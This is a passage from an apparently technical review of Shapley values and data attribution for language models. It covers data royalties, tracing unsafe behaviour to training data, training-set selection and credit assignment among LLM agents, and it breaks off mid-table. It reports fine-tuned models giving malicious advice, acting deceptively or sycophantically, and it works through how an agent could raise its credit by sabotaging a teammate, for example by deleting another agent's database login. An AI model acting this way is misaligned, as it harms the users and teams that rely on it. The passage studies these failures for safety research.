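About 16% of the pieces of text had negative second-order scores. When Wang and colleagues removed them and retrained, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach a test loss of 3.75. Some of the removed text looked normal and may just have been unlike the test data. The rest was blank or consisted of meaningless numbers, so it would be useful to know how well a simple filter for blank and garbled text would have done.

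The scores also changed during training. When the test data was mathematical text, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then had a negative effect that faded to zero. Papers from arXiv, a site where scientists post their work, made by far the largest contribution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns basic language from general text early on, and that this text matters less later. The scores of all kinds of text shrank as training went on, so a piece of text can score lower just because it comes up later, as in the two-copy example.

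In another test, they took three training texts and had GPT-4 write versions of each that were progressively less similar. For each version, they ranked all the training texts by score and checked where the original came. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on DistilGPT-2, a smaller model. A rank of 1 is best:

| Version | GPT-2: In-Run | GPT-2: influence functions | GPT-2: word overlap | DistilGPT-2: In-Run for SGD | DistilGPT-2: In-Run for Adam |
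|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 166 | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 150 | 7 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 2 | 193 | 97 |
| Similar topic only | 142 | 292 | 20,917 | 233 | 69 |
| Number of texts ranked | 320,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On GPT-2, the gradient methods found the original training text even when the new text shared only its topic. For example, they matched a story about a violinist who discovers jazz to an article about a band recruiting musicians. Word overlap failed completely on texts that shared only a topic, although it was the best method for heavy paraphrases. The SGD version did much worse on DistilGPT-2, where it ranked the original 166th out of about 1,000 even when the test text contained it.

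### From contribution to royalties

Wang and colleagues conclude that some owners of training data should get royalties for a model's output even when it doesn't resemble their work. Their experiment is weak support for this because it used only three original texts, and GPT-4, not the model under study, wrote the "outputs". A high rank also doesn't imply a large share. The text ranked 142nd out of 320,000 could still account for a tiny part of the drop in loss.

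Using these scores to pay data owners would raise further problems. In the two-copy example, two owners of identical texts would get In-Run scores of 0.375 and 0.094 only because training used one text first. Data Shapley with retraining would treat them equally, but it would reward an owner for submitting duplicates. If one copy is enough, two owners who submit one copy each split its value equally, but an owner who submits a second copy gets two thirds. Someone would also have to decide whether owners of data with negative scores owe money.

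Cost is another obstacle. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per image, while an accurate attribution method took two hours to trace one image to a training set of 100,000. They trained a fast search system to imitate the slow method, which cut the time to a few seconds. But their system predicts only how training images rank, so it doesn't produce shares that add up to a total. In-Run scoring adds little computation during training, but it needs the test examples in advance, and the outputs that would earn royalties don't exist until after training. Developers could save checkpoints and approximate the scores later.

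Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that evidence that contested data contributed to a model never gives permission to train on it. At most, contribution scores could help divide a payment that a law or contract already requires.

### Tracing unsafe behaviour

Recent work on unsafe behaviour mostly uses influence functions or direct comparisons of gradients instead of Shapley values. An influence function estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would fall if training gave slightly more weight to $z$:

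$$\nabla \ell(w, z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(w, z).$$

Here $w$ are the final parameters and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. This approximates leave-one-out, and researchers can calculate it after they discover a problem.

Much of this work is about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving malicious advice or acting deceptively in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen with models fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

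Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether some bad examples affect a model's behaviour more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and had another model judge its answers to 44 questions. For each method of choosing which examples to remove, they removed a fifth of them and repeated the training 12 times. They used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, as a comparison.

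| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores help identify which training data makes a model misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data, the most influential tenth led to about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth to about 20 points less. The scores worked best on the model that produced them, so an audit of one model may not carry over well to another.

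But no small group of examples was responsible. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. As in an OR game with very many players, removing one example would change almost nothing, and Shapley values would divide the credit into tiny shares. Those shares could still help rank the examples, but deleting a few with the highest scores is unlikely to fix the model.

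*Concept Influence* (2026) similarly uses retraining to test rankings of fine-tuning data by their effect on "evil" and sycophantic traits. It also finds that examples in the same category can differ in how misaligned they are.

Behaviour that comes from preference training may be even harder to trace. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studied sycophancy in a model after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Less than 1% of the data had a detectable sycophantic signal. Filtering the data reduced sycophancy, but the model also learned less of what the training was supposed to teach, much as it would with a lower learning rate. The cause may be a weak tendency spread over many ordinary-looking examples.

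The choice of players, such as documents or tokens, matters here as well. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues that traced toxic language in a small model to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Scoring tokens instead, and penalizing about 2% of them during training, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. Each document's score had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and unusual tokens in harmless text.

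Long test outputs cause a similar problem. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports that tracing a whole unsafe answer to training data often fails, because both safe and unsafe examples influence a long answer.

Additivity helps separate these effects when $v$ is a sum over test examples. A researcher can score every answer once, then add the scores for harmful answers and subtract those for harmless ones, which removes much of the credit for things that both kinds of answer need, such as grammar. Paulo and colleagues used the same idea when they weighted the gradient of each answer by how its alignment rating compared with the average for that question. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the gradients of non-toxic text. The method doesn't work for measures that aren't sums over examples, such as whether a model gives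 at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

### Shapley methods and influence functions on benchmarks

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark for comparing attribution methods on language models. It includes no Shapley method. The closest is the gradient dot product, which resembles a first-order In-Run score but uses a trained model instead of adding up every step. One task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, some of the harmless examples are refusals of harmful requests. Another task is to find the training examples that support a fact. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B, where 1 is a perfect score:

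| Method | Unsafe data | Unsafe data, with refusals | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 | **0.584** |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| WildGuard | **0.827** | **0.817** | – |

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so an example can't score highly just because its gradient is large. That helped in all three columns, but the scores no longer add up to the drop in loss. The efficiency axiom seems worth giving up when the goal is to find relevant examples.

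The attribution methods often misclassified refusals as unsafe examples, presumably because both discuss the same dangerous topics. Refusals hardly affected WildGuard. However, detecting unsafe text is a different task from finding the text that makes a model unsafe. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and influence functions did so less well, but filtering with influence functions changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard.

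The direct comparisons between In-Run scores and influence functions favour In-Run, but they are limited. Wang and colleagues calculated influence only for GPT-2's last linear layers, which may have made influence functions perform worse. Ding and colleagues' Adam version of In-Run also did better than influence functions, but on a very small model. Neither comparison involved unsafe behaviour, for which the best retraining evidence so far supports influence functions and gradient similarity.

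## Do the highest-scoring examples make the best training set?

Developers often want a smaller training set, because training on less data costs less and some examples make the model worse. Keeping the $k$ examples with the highest Data Shapley scores may not give them the subset of size $k$ with the highest value, because the scores divide the credit for the whole dataset.

Suppose either of two identical training examples can teach a model a topic that adds 0.60 to its accuracy, and a third example teaches another topic that adds 0.25. The two copies split the credit for their topic equally, so the scores are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25.

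| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One copy and the third example | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The two highest-scoring examples are the worst possible pair to train on. A random pair would do better, with an average accuracy of 0.77. The scores still divide credit reasonably for the full set, but each copy's score averages over coalitions with and without the other copy, and a copy adds nothing once the other is in the training set.

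Leave-one-out scores each copy 0 and the third example 0.25, so it leads to a good pair here. But a developer who used these scores to keep only one example would choose the third, worth 0.25, over a copy worth 0.60. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the example that raises the value most, gets both choices right. However, it needs a training run for every remaining candidate at every step, or about 95,000 runs to choose 100 examples out of 1,000.

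### Different games with the same scores

Some studies have found Data Shapley much better than random selection, and others have found it no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, tried to explain this by treating selection as a choice between two subsets, $S_1$ and $S_2$. Someone who knows only the Shapley scores has to decide whether $v(S_1) \geq v(S_2)$ or $v(S_1) < v(S_2)$. Let $p_1$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all games where the first statement is true, and $p_2$ the lowest over all games where the second is true. Then for any way of using the scores,

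$$p_1 + p_2 \leq 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2, so no rule based on the scores has a better worst case than a coin toss. The theorem resembles the one by Bilodeau and colleagues about feature scores and holds for a similar reason, which is that which of the two subsets is better can differ between games with the same scores.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, three owners supply three kinds of data, each worth 1/3. In the first case, each owner has a different kind. In the second, owners 1 and 2 have the same two kinds, and owner 3 has the remaining one.

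| Owners included | Each has a different kind | Owners 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Every owner scores 1/3 in both cases. A developer who can afford only two owners can choose any pair in the first case but needs owner 3 in the second. The second game is the first plus one third of the exclusive-or game between owners 1 and 2, which doesn't change any scores. Subtracting that game instead would also leave the scores unchanged, but it would make owners 1 and 2 a better pair than owners 1 and 3.

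Like the theorem about feature scores, this result covers only the worst case. It also assumes that the developer knows only the scores, which often isn't true. A developer who estimated the scores by training on thousands of subsets also knows how well each subset did, and could keep the best one of the right size.

### When the highest scores are the right ones

Wang and colleagues also describe a class of games in which keeping the highest scores is always optimal. They call them monotonically transformed modular functions:

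$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big).$$

Each example has a fixed weight $w_i$, and $f$ is any increasing function. The best subset of any size consists of the examples with the largest weights. Replacing an example with one of larger weight never lowers the value of a coalition, so ranking the examples by Shapley value gives the same order as ranking them by weight.

These games don't have to be additive. For instance, some classifiers let every training example vote on the label of a new input. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the classifier labels a given input correctly and 0 otherwise, the weights are the votes, and $f$ jumps from 0 to 1 when their total is high enough.

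The game with two copies isn't in this class. A copy alone is worth more than the third example alone, so the copy would need a larger weight than the third example. But when one copy is present, the third example adds more than the other copy, so the copy would need a smaller weight.

Data Shapley should work well when a dataset contains mislabelled examples. Suppose replacing a mislabelled example with a correct one never makes the model worse, whatever else is in the training set. Then, if $k$ examples are correct, they have the $k$ highest scores and are the best training set of size $k$. This guarantee covers only that size, so it doesn't help a developer choose among the correct examples.

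The experiments fit this account. Wang and colleagues took 200 training examples from each of several small datasets, trained logistic regression models, and estimated the scores from 40,000 subsets. They also drew 50,000 random subsets of each size. With the original labels, the examples that Data Shapley chose were sometimes slightly better than the average random subset, sometimes worse, and far below the best one. When many labels had been flipped, Data Shapley came close to the best random subset or beat it. The best random subset's performance is partly luck, however, because the researchers used the same validation examples (data held back to measure performance) to pick it and to judge it.

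To predict whether Data Shapley will work on a given dataset, Wang and colleagues fit a function $\tilde v$ of the form above to the values of the sampled subsets and calculate

$$\frac{E\big[(v(S) - \tilde v(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(v(S))}.$$

This is $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is the measure of faithfulness from the section on interactions. It needs no additional training runs, since estimating the scores already produced the values. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, Data Shapley selected data well when the fit was good. Its results varied widely when the fit was poor, because it can also succeed in games outside this class. The test is less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

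### Finding errors in alignment data

Errors in human ratings matter for alignment because developers train models on them. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for such errors without any training. They put one example in a language model's prompt and measured how much it changed the log-probability of the response in a similar example. If $v(S)$ is that log-probability with the examples in $S$ in the prompt, they calculated only

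$$v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset),$$

which is the marginal contribution of example $j$ when it enters first. On average, this had a rank correlation of 0.66 with an estimate of the full Shapley value that took 19 times as much computation. Two halves of the full estimate had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so the shortcut lost fairly little.

The score can't be used to identify redundant examples, because it doesn't account for what happens when several examples are present together. This is a bigger problem for choosing a training set than for finding errors, because a wrong label is usually harmful regardless of the other examples in the set.

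In HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, Song and colleagues flagged 344 of the 8,433 top-rated responses because these made other top-rated responses much less likely. They then matched flagged responses with similar ones that had low ratings, which gave 70 pairs. Another language model found no contradiction in most of these pairs, but it judged that 18 had contradictory ratings, compared with 4 of 70 pairs chosen at random from unflagged responses.

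They also examined 160,800 pairs of responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. After they corrected or removed flagged pairs and retrained the model, it agreed with human preferences about half a percentage point more often.

KNN-Shapley approximates a language model's Shapley values with less compute by replacing the model with a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest examples. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for this classifier, but on HelpSteer2 they had almost no correlation (0.0003) with the estimated Shapley values for the language model.

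### How redundancy weakens the guarantee

For clean data, the main problem is redundancy. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, measure it with a quantity called curvature. They assume that an example never lowers the value of a set and never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. The curvature is then

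$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}{v(\{i\})}.$$

The fraction compares what an example adds when it enters last with what it achieves alone. Chi and colleagues prove that the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values are worth at least $(1-c)^2$ times as much as the best $k$ examples. In an additive game, $c = 0$, so the selection is optimal. With $c = 0.5$, the selection is guaranteed only 25% of the best possible value.

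With the two copies, $c = 1$, so the guarantee is 0, although the highest-scoring pair reaches 71% of the best accuracy. A single exact duplicate removes the guarantee for a whole dataset, even if the duplicate hardly affects performance. Chi and colleagues accept that the bound is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success.

They also calculated the order of adding examples that gives the highest average accuracy across all training-set sizes. On eight datasets, the best existing scoring method fell 8% to 24% short of this optimum, and on one of them, random selection did better than every scoring method. In another test, they made the examples in each class more alike by averaging their features, and the mean accuracy with Data Shapley fell from 0.738 to 0.595. This fits the theory, but averaging also removes information, so accuracy might have fallen even with the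 best possible selection.

In the case with two copies, the best order is one copy, then the third example, then the other copy. A score that produces this order must give the two copies different values, which violates symmetry. Symmetry makes sense for paying the owners of the two copies, but it is unhelpful when the aim is to keep only one of them.

### NASH: a separate score for every question

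Tian and colleagues keep the Shapley value but stop using a single score for each example. They call a game Shapley-informative if the scores in a subset usually reveal its value. Formally, for a random subset $M$ of size $m$ and some function $f$,

$$\Pr\left[\,\Big|v(M) - f\Big(\sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v)\Big)\Big| \leq \epsilon\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The definition allows any $f$, but choosing the highest scores is justified only if $f$ is increasing. With the two copies, setting $f(0.60) = 0.60$ and $f(0.55) = 0.85$ gives the exact accuracy of every pair, even though the pair with the highest sum is the worst.

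Validation accuracy generally isn't Shapley-informative, because it averages over many kinds of questions. Two training examples with equal scores can help with different questions, and adding up the scores of the chosen examples doesn't show how much they overlap. In the game with three data owners, the scores of every pair add up to 2/3, but in the second case the pairs' values range from 2/3 to 1.

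Tian and colleagues therefore make a separate game for each validation question $q$, where $v_q(S)$ is 1 if the model trained on $S$ answers correctly and 0 if not. They assume that each training example is a "consistent player" in each game, meaning it either never turns a right answer into a wrong one or never turns a wrong answer into a right one. In their test on one small dataset, the median training example broke this rule in 0.025% of its marginal contributions. This gives only limited support for the assumption, because one example out of 200 rarely changes an answer, and a contribution of 0 can't break the rule.

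Under this assumption, subsets that lead to a right answer have higher total scores on average than subsets that lead to a wrong one. A threshold on the total can then predict the answer. If a random subset includes each of $n$ examples with probability $m/n$, the paper bounds the chance of a wrong prediction by

$$\delta = \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\sigma^2 + \frac{4}{3}\phi_{\max}\gamma}\right),$$

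where $\gamma$ is the gap between the two averages, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the total score, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest score, ignoring sign. The paper's illustration chooses 400 of 2,000 examples, with $\gamma = 0.25$, $\sigma^2 = 0.0109$ and $\phi_{\max} = 0.0105$, and reports a $\delta$ of about 0.004. But those inputs give about 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, so the experiments are stronger support for the method than this bound.

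The separate scores need no additional training, because measuring accuracy already means checking every question. The difficulty is how to combine them. If we average an example's scores over a set $Q$ of questions, additivity (in its stronger form, linearity) gives

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi_i(v_q) = \phi_i\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} v_q\Big),$$

which is the example's original Data Shapley score. Averaging therefore throws away the information about which questions each example helps with, and the developer ends up choosing both copies again.

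NASH (Non-linear Aggregation of SHapley-informative components) instead adds up the chosen examples' scores for each question, then applies a function with diminishing returns. It looks for the subset $M$ of size $m$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{q \in Q} -\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(v_q)\Big).$$

Each additional point of credit for a question adds less benefit than the one before, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the benefit declines. NASH adds examples greedily, using existing scores instead of new training runs. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took less than a minute.

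To apply it to the two copies, suppose there are 100 questions, 60 on the first topic and 25 on the second. Each copy scores 1/2 on the 60 questions, and the third example scores 1 on the 25. With $\lambda = 2$, the objective rises by these amounts:

| Step | A copy | Third example |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | **37.9** | 21.6 |
| Second choice | 14.0 | **21.6** |

NASH chooses one copy and then the third example, and these two make the best pair. With $\lambda$ below about 0.67, the function is too close to a straight line, so NASH chooses both copies.

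NASH can still choose badly when there are many copies. Suppose there are ten copies instead of two, and a fourth example covers five more questions. Each copy scores 1/10 on each of its 60 questions, so NASH still treats those questions as mostly uncovered after choosing one copy. With $\lambda = 2$, it chooses the third example and one copy, and then a useless second copy instead of the fourth example.

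Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small datasets with logistic and ridge regression, and on three language tasks with two older language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. The language tasks were judging film reviews, recognizing paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence implies another. The researchers used FreeShap to estimate the scores for the language models. NASH did better than random selection and Data Shapley at every training-set size in the main experiments, and on the language tasks it also beat influence functions and two other attribution methods. It stayed ahead when the researchers flipped up to 30% of the labels, although Data Shapley improved relative to random selection. All the functions with diminishing returns did better than plain averaging, which supports the explanation based on additivity.

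The paper shows these gains as curves, without a table of numbers. It measures success by validation accuracy, and the scores also come from validation questions. NASH uses much more detail about those questions than Data Shapley does, so part of its advantage might disappear on new questions.

### Choosing data for instruction and preference tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good responses. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), removing low-value examples cuts costs without reducing accuracy, and prioritizing high-value ones speeds up training and improves the final model. The evidence above supports the first claim better than the second, at least when the low-value examples are harmful. The previous section described one such case, the removal of text with negative In-Run scores.

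In *SHED*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate why individually good examples may not make the best training set. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 examples that another selection method had rated highly, and it scored 40.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With 10,000 random examples, it scored 39.13%. It scored highest, 40.92%, with 5,000 from each group, although the differences are small.

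SHED is designed to keep the data varied. It sorts the examples into 3,000 clusters of similar text and estimates Shapley values only for the example nearest the centre of each cluster. It removes these central examples in groups of 60 and fine-tunes the model again after each removal, which takes about 500 runs for ten passes. Each cluster then gets its central example's score. One version of SHED takes examples from the highest-scoring clusters until it has enough. The other draws from all clusters, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\phi_i}$, where $\phi_i$ is the score of cluster $i$.

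These are the accuracies of LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from each source. ARC-Challenge is a test of school science.

| Selection method | MMLU data: MMLU | MMLU data: ARC | WizardLM data: MMLU | WizardLM data: ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.9 | 45.1 | 33.1 | 46.0 |
| Dataset quantization | 39.9 | 46.4 | 33.2 | 48.7 |
| Importance resampling | 40.2 | 45.7 | 33.9 | 47.7 |
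| SHED, highest clusters | **44.8** | 47.1 | **35.4** | 49.5 |
| SHED, weighted clusters | 43.9 | **47.2** | 34.9 | **49.9** |
| All data | 45.6 | 46.0 | 33.2 | 48.0 |

SHED beat the other selection methods in every column and the full dataset in three of the four. But He and colleagues calculated the scores with a tenth of the MMLU test questions and then evaluated the result on the MMLU test. The ARC results don't have this problem, but SHED beat the best competing method there by only about one percentage point.

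Shapley values may also contribute little to the weighted version's results. By the efficiency axiom, the 3,000 scores add up to the total gain in accuracy, so the average score is tiny and $e^{\phi_i}$ is close to 1. Unless a few scores were far above average, SHED drew from all clusters almost equally. A comparison with equal sampling from the same clusters would show how much the scores help.

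Methods that aim directly at coverage don't need Shapley values. Chi and colleagues link each training example to the reference examples it resembles, then greedily choose training examples that cover as many reference examples as possible. They chose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions this way to train Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average accuracy on three tests was 63.9%, compared with 62.9% when examples were scored separately by similarity and 62.8% when they were chosen at random. The one-point gain is modest, but scoring examples separately was barely better than random selection.

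When a developer is choosing among whole datasets, it may be possible to compare every combination. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, treat each source of preference data as a player. They consider methods such as direct preference optimization and train on one source after another. If training reaches the exact optimum each time, the model for a coalition $S$ of sources satisfies

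$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] + C_S(x),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_i$ is the model trained only on source $i$, and $C_S(x)$ doesn't depend on the response $y$. With eight sources, eight training runs are then enough to work out how all 255 coalitions would rank any set of responses. Real training only approximates the optimum, so the formula is approximate too. Tamine and colleagues use it to calculate Shapley values, which is reasonable for dividing credit or payment among the sources. But a developer who only wants the best combination can read it directly from the estimated coalition values.

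## Can Shapley values assign credit and blame fairly in a team of agents?

Agents, unlike training examples, can change in response to how they are scored. If developers train each agent in a team on the credit it receives, training will reinforce whatever raises that credit, including behaviour that doesn't help the team. A scoring rule for agents therefore has to create the right incentives as well as divide the team's result sensibly.

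### From a shared reward to separate ones

The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent the same reward. If two agents do good work and a third adds nothing, training reinforces the third agent's idleness as strongly as the others' work. The signal is still correct on average, as it is when every token in a response gets the same reward, but it gets noisier as the team grows.

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning studied this problem long before language models, mostly with simple games and simulated robots. One early solution was the difference reward,

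$$D_i = R(a) - R(a_{-i}, c_i),$$

where $a$ is the joint action of all the agents, $a_{-i}$ is the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$. This is leave-one-out with the default action as the baseline. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so any change in its action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

The difficulty is finding out what the reward would have been under the default action. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a method from 2018, estimates this with a learned function $Q(s, a)$ that predicts the team's future reward from the situation $s$ and the joint action. It compares the agent's action with the average over the actions the agent might have taken instead:

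$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i)).$$

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as isolating the marginal effect of each agent's action. But if either of two agents could have done the task alone, neither has a marginal effect. Later methods estimated Shapley values instead, using a learned function like COMA's to predict the value of each coalition.

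Another family of methods restricts the form of the game. VDN assumes that the team's value is a sum of one term per agent, and QMIX allows any increasing function of such terms. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that all these methods rely on small sets of recurring actions, but language models rarely write the same text twice.

### SHARP and its leave-one-out credit

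*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP, which trains a team of language-model agents to answer difficult questions. A planner splits the question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code. The same model, Qwen3-8B, plays every role with different prompts. For a complete run $\tau$, agent $m$ receives

$$0.9\,R(\tau) + 0.9\,C_m + 0.1\,T_m.$$

$R(\tau)$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and every agent gets it. $C_m$ is the agent's own credit, and $T_m$ measures how well its tool calls worked. A worker's credit is

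$$C_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau \text{ without } m).$$

SHARP finds the second term by hiding the worker's result and letting the planner answer without it. One question was what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. After a worker searched the web, the team correctly answered 92%. Without the search result, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1. The planner's credit is a constant times the average of its workers' credits, counting negative ones as 0.

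The S in SHARP stands for "Shapley-based", and Zhang describes the method as sampling coalitions. But the formula compares the full team with only one smaller coalition, so it is leave-one-out. The difference is clear if two workers play the AND game, where the team needs both, or the OR game, where either is enough:

| Game | SHARP credits | Total | Shapley values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
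| AND | 1, 1 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |

Failing the efficiency axiom probably does little harm, because SHARP trains with a version of GRPO that rescales each agent's rewards separately, so the credits wouldn't keep their original total anyway. Leave-one-out may even be better for training. If one worker has already found the answer, SHARP gives no credit to a second worker that finds it again, while a Shapley value would reinforce the wasted work.

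The zeros make the credits hard to interpret. After training, 12.96% of workers had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with zero credit. The paper suggests many of these calls may be redundant or neutral. But two workers who back each other up also get zero each, so a developer who removed every worker with zero credit could make the team fail.

Mistakes in scoring the answers also carry over into the credits. One question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". SHARP classed this worker as harmful, so it received a credit of −1 for correcting a false premise.

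The strongest competing method was MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but gives them only a shared reward. These are the results on four sets of questions:

| Test | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 47.00 | **50.76** |
| GAIA-text | 31.65 | **33.70** |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | **8.50** |
| FRAMES | 37.10 | **37.29** |
| Average | 30.81 | **32.56** |

SHARP did better on every test, but the paper gives no margins of error for these scores. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so the gain of 3.76 points amounts to seven or eight questions. Giving credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.60, and giving it only to workers raised it to 48.00. More than half of the full gain therefore appeared only when both got credit. The paper attributes this to better coordination, but with 200 questions it could easily be partly luck.

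The extra runs without each worker also raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, so it would help to know how MATPO does with twice the computation. The trained team wrote fewer tokens, though, about 8,300 per question instead of 9,100. The results give some support to adding individual credit to a shared reward, but they don't show that Shapley values help, because none of the experiments used them.

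### Replaying a run without some of the agents

Yang and colleagues propose a framework that uses Shapley values. Their example is a team with a planner, a database agent that runs queries, and an analyst that interprets the results. An evaluator gives the team's output a score between 0 and 1. The value of a coalition $S$ is the score when a baseline replaces every agent outside $S$.

To find this value, the framework replays the original run until the first turn of an absent agent. From then on, the agents in $S$ write new messages with the same random seeds, and baseline outputs, such as empty messages or the outputs of a fixed reference model, replace those of the absent agents. Three agents form only eight coalitions, but for larger teams, Yang and colleagues suggest sampling random orders of entry.

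The baseline matters as much here as for input features. Suppose the planner and the database agent are both essential. If the baseline for the database agent is an empty table, this is the AND game and each gets 1/2. If the baseline is a weaker database agent that gives the team an average score of 0.8, the planner gets 0.9 and the database agent gets 0.1. Yang and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that a specialist's baseline be a weaker model of the same kind, so that the specialist gets credit only for what it adds beyond basic skill.

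They also state that the agents' shares add up to the team's score. As with SCAR and blank text, this holds only if a team made up entirely of baselines scores 0.

The framework then divides each agent's share among its messages. A judge, which can be another language model, labels each message +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether it supports the agent's overall contribution. If agent $i$ has Shapley value $\phi_i$ and writes $k_i$ messages, message $t$ gets

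$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar s_i)\right),$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the label, $\bar s_i$ is the agent's average label and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels matter. An agent with a share of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1 would give them 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 if $\lambda = 0.25$.

The framework doesn't use Shapley values when the team fails, because dividing a score of 0 does little to identify who made the mistake. Instead, it looks for the first message where the run went wrong and trains the agent to prefer a corrected version. To find this message quickly, it uses a binary search, which checks the middle of the run, then repeatedly halves the part that could contain the error. But binary search can miss the first error if a later message repairs the damage, and Yang and colleagues explicitly allow for such repairs.

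The paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

### When duplication, sabotage and cloning pay

Yang and colleagues also claim that Shapley values discourage competition within a team. They say that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit, and that sabotage doesn't benefit the saboteur because it leaves less reward to divide. The paper gives no worked examples of this, and both claims can fail even in a team of two agents.

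Suppose A can complete a task alone and gets the full reward of 1. If B joins and does the same work, this becomes the OR game, and Shapley values give each agent 1/2. B takes half of A's credit without improving the result. The claim that duplicating work earns no credit is true of leave-one-out, which gives B nothing, but not of Shapley values.

Now suppose A permanently disables B, perhaps by deleting B's database login. B can no longer achieve anything alone, so it becomes a null player. The team still succeeds because A can do the task alone, and A's share rises from 1/2 to 1.

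Sabotage can pay even when it lowers the team's reward. Suppose each agent scores 0.8 alone and they score 1 together, so each gets 0.5. If A disables B, the team's score falls to 0.8, but A gets all of it. The table shows A's reward under three rules:

| Rule | Either is enough: before | After sabotage | Both improve the score: before | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
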